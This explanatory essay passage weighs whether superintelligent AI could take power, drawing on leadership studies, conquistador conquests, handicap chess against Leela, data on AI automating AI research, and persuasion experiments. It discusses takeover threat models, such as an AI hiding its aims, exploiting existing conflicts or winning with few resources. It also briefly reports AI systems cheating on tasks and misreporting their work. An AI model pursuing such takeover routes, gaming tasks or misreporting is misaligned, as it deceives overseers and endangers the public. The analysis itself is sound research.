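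Another commenter pointed out that today's AI systems depend heavily on people having written down what they knew. A developer with modern computers and software in 1950 could have done little with them, because there was no internet to train on. Much human knowledge still isn't in writing. Burke and Wills could read, but no book they carried explained how to prepare nardoo. An AI system that had read everything could similarly lack the knowledge it needed in a factory or a laboratory, until it got practice or somebody showed it what to do.

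Humans and AI systems share a body of inherited knowledge, which is the largest difference from the case of humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can't read human books or use human tools against people. People keep everything they have taught to AI systems, and can also use any of the systems' discoveries that they understand. An AI population would have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees only if it built up knowledge that people could not learn, or could not learn in time to use.

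## How far ability outweighs resources among people and in handicap chess

People differ much less from one another than from other apes. Several large studies have measured whether more intelligent people end up in charge. Chess allows a cleaner comparison because a strong engine can start with fewer pieces than its opponent, so its disadvantage can be counted.

### Intelligence and status among people

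*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People in such samples have often already passed some kind of selection, so they are more alike in intelligence than the general population. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.27. If that figure is right and both traits follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is the better leader about 59% of the time.

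The correlation between intelligence and leadership was higher when researchers used other people's impressions of someone's intelligence instead of a written test. The correlation between test scores and ratings of a leader's effectiveness was only 0.17. Seeming intelligent may help people to lead, but people who admire a leader may also assume that he or she is clever.

Sweden has unusually good data on this question because for decades it required nearly all young men to take a cognitive test before military service. Psychologists also interviewed them and scored traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Researchers can match these scores to what the men did later.

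In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish municipal politicians were on average significantly more intelligent than the population, and also scored higher for leadership. Some economic models predict instead that politics will attract less able people, who give up less by leaving other work. The politicians still scored higher when the researchers accounted for family background, so the difference doesn't just reflect the advantages of growing up in a successful family.

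Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. About 26,000 of the men who enlisted between 1970 and 1996 became chief executives, according to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*. Those who ran large companies scored about one standard deviation above average on the cognitive test at enlistment, higher than roughly 84% of men and about the same as Swedish doctors. These executives stood out more for their interview scores, which were about 1.5 standard deviations above average.

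On a combined measure of cognitive ability, interview score and height, the median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population. In an earlier version of the work, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) reported that these executives were in the top 0.2% for pay. So for every man with pay that high, about 25 had traits at least as good as the typical executive's. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the extra pay. Adams and colleagues concluded that such traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

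Ability may even stop rising with income among the highest earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) used the same kind of test scores for 59,387 Swedish men and followed their careers for 11 years. Ability rose with wages across most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

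This result shows the average ability of men at each wage, not the average wage of men at each level of ability. If a few men of ordinary ability won a lottery every year, they would lower the average ability of the top 1%, even if greater ability still raised everyone else's pay. A plateau among top earners could therefore mean that luck or family connections determine who gets the very highest wages, while extra ability still raises pay in general.

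The plateau is also in dispute. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports that the relationship gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at earnings for a given ability or ability for given earnings. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where some of the original research took place, acknowledged that the findings cover only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden.

### Extending the results to a much larger gap

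The correlation between intelligence and power in these studies depends on how much the people in them vary in intelligence. They differ by a few standard deviations at most, so luck, health, family and personality can easily outweigh intelligence. The studies therefore don't show that intelligence has little to do with power in general, or that a superintelligence would gain little from having more of it.

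Suppose that two people differ in intelligence by d standard deviations and that the correlation with leadership is r. If the relationship is a straight line and the other influences follow a normal distribution, the more intelligent person is the better leader with probability

Φ(r·d / √(2(1 − r²)))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With r = 0.27, a gap of one standard deviation gives 58%, a gap of three gives 72%, and a gap of ten gives 98%. So even with this weak correlation, the result is close to a coin toss for two colleagues but nearly certain when the gap is large enough.

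But the straight line is an assumption that nobody has tested over anything like ten standard deviations. If extra intelligence stops helping at some point, as Keuschnigg and colleagues' results might suggest, the probability could stay near 60% however wide the gap. If a new ability such as language appears, the probability could jump. The human data fit all of these possibilities, so they don't justify confidence either that a superintelligence would dominate or that it wouldn't.

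They also measure success within rules that limit what ability can obtain. A company has one chief executive, and a brilliant employee who took the job by force would go to prison. Leaders mostly hold power because voters, directors or colleagues gave it to them. This evidence is relevant to AI systems that gain influence because people trust them, but much less relevant to a system that tries to take control against everyone's wishes.

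### Three conquests by small forces

In some historical cases, people did take control against resistance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the *AI 2027* scenario, discussed three in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

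Kokotajlo was answering the view that an AI system could take over the world only if it first had more power than everyone else combined. The conquerors began with a tiny share of the world's resources. Their technology was better than their opponents', but this was before the scientific and industrial revolutions, and he didn't think the lead was enormous. They knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. In 1520 Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. If such small forces could succeed, Kokotajlo argued, a takeover by an AI system with few resources is less implausible than many people think. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

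The small number of Europeans is misleading, because perhaps 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, the Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men conquered empires. That idea came partly from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that Spanish writers belittled the native population to justify what they had done.

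Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had expelled Cortés, along with a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca ruler, and two of his sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease gave Afonso no such help, so a small force could win without it. That is true, but Afonso's ships carried heavy guns, he gained allies through local rivalries, and he needed to hold only harbours, not the countries behind them.

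In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo later predicted what he would learn from further reading. He guessed that guns had mattered less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, but gave only a 20% chance that his whole ranking was right. He also expected to find that disease had helped Pizarro mostly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war. After reading some histories, he said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

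The three cases also leave out failures. In 1510 Khoikhoi herders near the Cape of Good Hope killed Francisco de Almeida, Afonso's predecessor as Portuguese governor in India, and more than fifty of his men. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors eventually reached Mexico. Three victories can show that a small force sometimes takes control of a large population, but not how often this happens.

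Nobody has a good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so the conquests are evidence that not every large difference in power comes from a difference in intelligence. Part of the Spaniards' advantage was knowledge. Pizarro could copy Cortés's method of taking the ruler hostage, whereas the Inca ruler had apparently never heard what happened in Mexico. Organisation also helped the Spaniards, because ships linked them to ports that could send more men, horses and weapons.

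These advantages don't require superhuman intelligence, and an AI system could have some of them. It could know far more than its opponents about how earlier takeovers succeeded, and it could offer help to one side in an existing conflict. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to join Cortés, and they could not know how much power his countrymen would eventually take from them. But the conquerors also had swords and could meet the emperor in person. An AI system would need people or machines to do anything comparable.

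### The Elo scale and the range of human skill

Chess removes the problem of comparing armies, because both sides normally begin with the same pieces, and it has a good measure of ability. A player's Elo rating rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. The expected score of a player rated D points below an opponent is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the rating gap D is 700, then 10^1.75 is about 56, and the weaker player's expected score E is 1/57, or about 1.7%. Over a hundred games, the weaker player would expect to score fewer than two points, perhaps from one win and a draw.

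Such upsets happen. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) reports that Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If Esipenko was about 800 points stronger, the formula gave his opponent an expected score of about 1%. The real chance was probably higher, because young players often improve faster than their ratings do. The game is famous because the result was so unlikely, and thousands of similar games that the favourites won received no attention.

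Vinding uses chess ratings to challenge a common picture of intelligence, in which a chimpanzee scores 60, an average person 98 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points above them. On that scale, people differ little from one another, and nearly all the room for improvement lies above Einstein. In chess, by contrast, Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is already most of the way from a beginner's rating to the estimated 3600 for perfect play. The history of computer chess also suggests that human ability varies widely. Computers first beat novices in the 1950s but took four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to beat the world champion.

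However, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is partly due to training. A person can gain more than a thousand rating points through years of practice without becoming more intelligent in general, so the wide range of chess ability doesn't show that people differ as widely in intelligence.

The estimated ceiling should also be treated with caution. By 2025 one of the main engine rating lists had Stockfish slightly above 3600. That list rates engines against each other, and its scale has drifted away from the one for people, so subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's doesn't give a reliable gap. The leading engines are certainly close to one another. The final of a major engine championship in April 2026 ended 59–41, a gap of only about 63 rating points (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). A small gap is to be expected near a ceiling, but it could also mean that the developers all use similar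 methods.

An engine could beat people by more than a perfect player would, even if perfect play is only 700 points above the best human. A perfect player knows which positions are won, drawn or lost against perfect replies. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect replies, so this knowledge gives no reason to prefer one move to another. An engine that also predicts which positions people find difficult can still win many games from lost positions. Developers have spent the past few years building such engines.

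### Chess with missing pieces

Volunteers have trained special versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play "at odds", which means starting without one or more pieces. The results show how much of this handicap in resources the engine's greater skill can overcome.

Before these versions existed, another engine, Komodo Dragon, had the best results against grandmasters in official matches where the engine started without a knight and each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at the same speed in which Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws.

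Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the two highest-rated players in the world, played three matches against the chess program Leela in 2025. He drew the match in which Leela started without its queen, where the games allowed very little time. With a few minutes for each player, he lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the special versions of Leela, gives the results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and writes that Nakamura had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

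More thinking time helps people a great deal. In January 2025 Leela played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin had an hour for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). He led 4–3 with one game left, according to Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

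A larger test took place in Jerusalem that November. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook and its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The opponents ranged from strong club players to an international master (one title below grandmaster), and they played for prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it played at least 97% accurately by a standard computer measure, and some people who played at 90% to 92% lost.

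| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s a move | 3–4, one game left |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s a move | 22–9 |
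| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | 14–20 |
| Queen for a knight | Felix Xie | 3 min + 1 s a move | 32–25 |

The last two rows come from a public challenge in March 2026, in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with one second added per move, and only Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, finished ahead. Leela often kept the position closed, so the human had to give back material to make progress. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

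Playing without a rook, Leela performed in fast games like a person rated about 2909 playing with all the pieces. In the long games in Jerusalem, the equivalent rating was 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the extra time accounts for about 600 points of the difference, but the two groups of opponents differed greatly, and Leela's equivalent rating tended to rise with the strength of its opponents. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it was 2417, which would reduce the difference to about 490 points.

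Kaufman estimates that in long games a person rated about 2400 should break even against the engine Leela when it starts without a rook, and a person rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. If so, Carlsen, rated around 2800, should score about 91% against the rook handicap and 76% against the knight handicap. Given enough time, the best human players can therefore use a modest advantage in resources to beat an engine that would easily beat them in an equal game.

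The rate at which ability replaces pieces varies with the time available, the pieces removed and the version of the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated that each point of material was worth roughly 70 rating points, so a knight, at three points, would be worth 210. Kaufman's later figures put 200 rating points between the knight and the rook, though he values the rook at only about one point of material more.

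Much of Leela's recent progress came from learning to play from behind. Its special versions keep positions complicated until the opponent makes a mistake, and they avoid exchanging pieces because exchanges make a material deficit matter more. Kaufman's example is that being behind 5 to 4 is worse than being behind 9 to 8, because the same one-point deficit is a larger share of what remains. About ten years ago, by Kaufman's account, the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in fast games when it started without a knight. Leela now beats much stronger players in fast games when it starts without a rook.

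Most of these figures come from the people who build and run the engines, and many of the games were informal. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* examines public games at larger handicaps, and its author thinks the statistics probably favour Leela. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players had money at stake and the organisers guarded against cheating.

### How real conflicts differ from chess

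Both players in a chess game see the whole board, and the rules never change. Kaufman's opponents knew how many pieces Leela lacked and that it was trying to beat them. In a conflict between people and an AI system, neither side would have information this good, because the system could hide its aims or abilities and people could hide safeguards from it.

The rules also stop either side from gaining resources except by promoting a pawn. Leela can't persuade an enemy bishop to change sides, which is roughly what Cortés did when he allied with Tlaxcala, and its opponent can't add a second queen before the game starts. Luuk's simulation of a superintelligent researcher is similarly restricted because nobody in it can bypass an approval. Real conflicts allow new moves and new defences, and chess can't show which side would benefit more from them.

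It also isn't clear what handicap an AI system would start with. A system with access to one company's servers might be many queens down, while one that already ran much of the economy might start ahead. No amount of skill wins from every position. The matches are a good reason not to assume that the side with more resources must win, but they don't show how to convert money, soldiers or electricity into chess pieces.

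Practice also helped Leela's opponents. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day of the challenge but finished ahead, and he said that earlier games against Leela without its queen had helped him prepare. People could likewise prepare for stronger AI systems by studying weaker ones, if the stronger systems behave similarly and people can try again after early defeats.

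## Measurements of AI's part in AI research

Whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much it already speeds up AI research and how quickly that help grows as the systems improve. The companies that build the systems hold nearly all the relevant data. They publish figures on how much of the work AI does and on how fast their models improve, and the two can be very different.

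### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved and added to its software in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. This measure gives more weight to a long routine program than to the few lines that make a new training method work, and it doesn't show who decided what to write.

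Anthropic also tests how well its models can speed up training code. It gives a model a working program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about fifty times in April 2026. This is a large gain in work that AI research needs, but the task has a clear goal and each attempt can be scored by its running time. Engineers have already spent years improving the code for the largest training runs, so that code can probably be sped up much less.

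The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, is meant to cover research more broadly. It rates work by how much of it Claude did. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does the work itself and people supervise only at a high level. The share that Claude led rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings, so they could have missed mistakes that a human reviewer would catch. The share doubled roughly once a month, which can't continue because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

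OpenAI said on 6 September, in *Research Acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so OpenAI's successes include tasks where the system had human help. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

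### Tests by outsiders

In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research of the kind that scientists publish. They used "shadow evaluations", in which agents try to answer the question of an unpublished paper, so that they can't have learned the answer in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such papers, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

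Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may judge answers that differ from their own too harshly. But the results are evidence against Alexandr Wang's claim that models mainly lack know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". These agents could do that work but produced research that experts on the question would not accept. Wang based his claim on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has not yet been validated. Even a valid proof would be weak evidence about AI research, because no one can check an idea in that field by reading it line by line.

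METR's time horizons are the best-known outside measure of what AI can do alone. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

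A model's horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50% success. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond all of them, and its position depends more on the shape of the curve than on METR's observations. METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end of the uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). By May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that level.

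The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. For 80% success, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes. If a project has ten steps and every one must succeed the first time, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish about 11% of such projects, and one that succeeds half the time will finish about one in a thousand. People who check the work can correct many of the failures, but then the project has to wait for them.

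### Why the share of work is not the rate of progress

Suppose AI does a share s of a research project k times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time |
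|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster. The largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do. So if AI's share of the work rises steadily, research could speed up only a little for years and then a great deal.

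The formula assumes that the tasks are done one after another and that the total amount of work stays the same. In practice, Claude also helps people with work it doesn't lead, which raises the pace but not this share. The share can also rise because AI takes on extra tasks, even if the pace doesn't change. If people do 100 tasks and AI adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI's share is 26%, but people still have 100 tasks to do.

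Researchers' impressions are another poor guide to the pace of research. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. In October 2026 Anthropic staff using its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

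### Whether progress has sped up

Until autumn 2026, published measurements gave little reason to think that AI had changed the pace of progress much. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI and reported finding none. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reviewed the data and found no improvement in how well OpenAI's models did on tasks from the company's real research.

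Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In that period AI went from assisting programmers to writing most of the code at Anthropic, but the score rose at nearly the same rate as before. Epoch also found that the growth rate almost doubled in April 2024, when AI was writing very little of AI companies' code, so such a doubling can have causes other than AI writing the code.

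AI could have contributed to research even if the index rises at a steady rate. If each point takes 10% more research than the last, gaining 15 points a year requires the amount of research to roughly quadruple annually. Companies have met this kind of growth in demand by buying more chips and hiring more people, and AI may now supply part of the increase. If so, progress would have slowed without it. The index can't separate AI's contribution from those of added chips and staff.

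METR published more direct evidence on 5 November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

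METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace rose by 90% and AI supplied 80% of that rise, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the sustained doubling Anthropic had been looking for, which falls within the range of uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and whose estimates Karnofsky had used, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

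METR's finding seems to conflict with Epoch's steady index because the two cover different models. Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR also had scores for several unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 when it published Haiku 5.5, and the newer, unreleased models raised METR's figure to 1.9. Someone looking only at released models could still reasonably argue, as thezvi accepts, that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Much of the case for acceleration therefore comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

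Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

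The redactions don't make METR's conclusion false, and METR had some independence. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, saying that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

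METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving faster at these than at the rest of research. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it had changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

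The report also gives some evidence about the generation time, which Ord wanted companies to disclose. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so the gaps between them were probably a month or two. A full generation may take longer, because companies can train models in parallel and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each of these models helped to develop the next.

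METR examined only Anthropic, and comparable evidence about other companies is much thinner. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that on 17 November OpenAI rated a new version of Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model gets that rating only if it helps the company's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. If the blog is right, the rating means that AI gives researchers substantial help, which is still far from automating their jobs.

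### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Burtsev's model showed that fast progress need not be self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress in AI research had not yet become self-sustaining. They estimated that each point on an index like Epoch's raised research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed. If the index rose 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.6 times as productive after a year, compared with about eight times for a 15% gain.

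Their estimate relies on engineers' reports about their own work, the same kind of evidence that METR considered very weak. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is further from sustaining itself than Cunningham and colleagues thought. But they also thought the gain was rising, and the doubling in Anthropic's staff polls within a few months is consistent with that, though such polls may be weak evidence too.

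In late September, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the fullest public case that the loop might become self-sustaining. It has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* (Stan, 2026).

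Chan and colleagues rely partly on Anthropic's figures for code and for work that Claude leads, so their paper doesn't independently confirm those figures. They add that the best systems can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could do tasks that take experts seconds. Some systems have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops usually have a lower standard than the main conference, so this acceptance is compatible with the rejections in the shadow evaluations. The paper also reports that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and that GPT-6 can't solve some debugging problems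 that experienced OpenAI researchers solved in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues write that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate AI research projects lasting months around the middle of 2028. A rough calculation from METR's data gives a similar result. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will be about 1,700 working hours by June 2028, or roughly ten months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025, it will be about 230 hours, or six weeks. Both calculations start from the least reliable part of METR's scale and assume 50% success on tasks with clear goals. A model could reach that success rate and still fail at a project whose goal changes as the researchers learn more.

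For the step from automation to explosion, the paper uses estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns ratio, all above the threshold of 1. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at the present rate would take five weeks. By then, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ today.

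The authors consider several things that could hold progress back, and say they have little evidence on most of them. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do. New text on the internet will be too scarce after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research may avoid this shortage, since agents can quickly test a change to a program and learn from the result, but such feedback is harder to get in biology. On tasks that resist automation, they have only the theoretical model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter, although a single large training run can take three months or more.

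They conclude that productivity gains "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They also say AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general. To narrow the uncertainty, they want governments to make companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess at such figures when they tried to find out whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

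### Why new data may not settle the dispute

More reporting might do less to resolve the disagreement than one would hope. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers with opposing views in July 2025. In their account of the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), they describe four ways in which automation might proceed:

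- Improvements build on one another, and AI makes research 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but its discoveries don't bring enough further progress, and its abilities level off early.
- AI does some kinds of work very quickly, while the rest stays with people and limits the overall pace.
- People keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

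In all four cases, AI's share of today's research tasks rises at first, so every side would expect a rise from 1% to 26%. Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to count against it. For example, if models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress can take it as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict quick improvement once that software is better. When AI automates another group of tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that these were the easy ones.

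METR's November report suggests that this is too pessimistic about near-term data. Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the workshop report, had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and many other people changed their forecasts after METR published. But METR's figures don't show whether a doubled pace will keep rising or level off, because someone who expects a plateau can accept them and say that AI hasn't reached it yet.

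Toner and colleagues suggest tracking AI's progress through a sequence of research skills: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and choosing a direction for the whole programme. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, so good data on those skills might arrive only shortly before AI could do the whole job. The shadow evaluations test some of these skills, but each new one requires an unpublished paper and authors willing to judge the agents' work.

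## What AI systems have been able to influence in the world

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to gain power partly by manipulating people, making money and breaking into computers. Current AI systems can do all three to some extent, so researchers can begin to measure how much influence the systems gain this way outside the companies that build them.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't say which were human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved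 people's ratings, compared with an AI chat about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

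The AI systems seem to have won through speed and volume, an advantage closer to Vinge's faster mind than to his better kind of mind. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The rules slowed the debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

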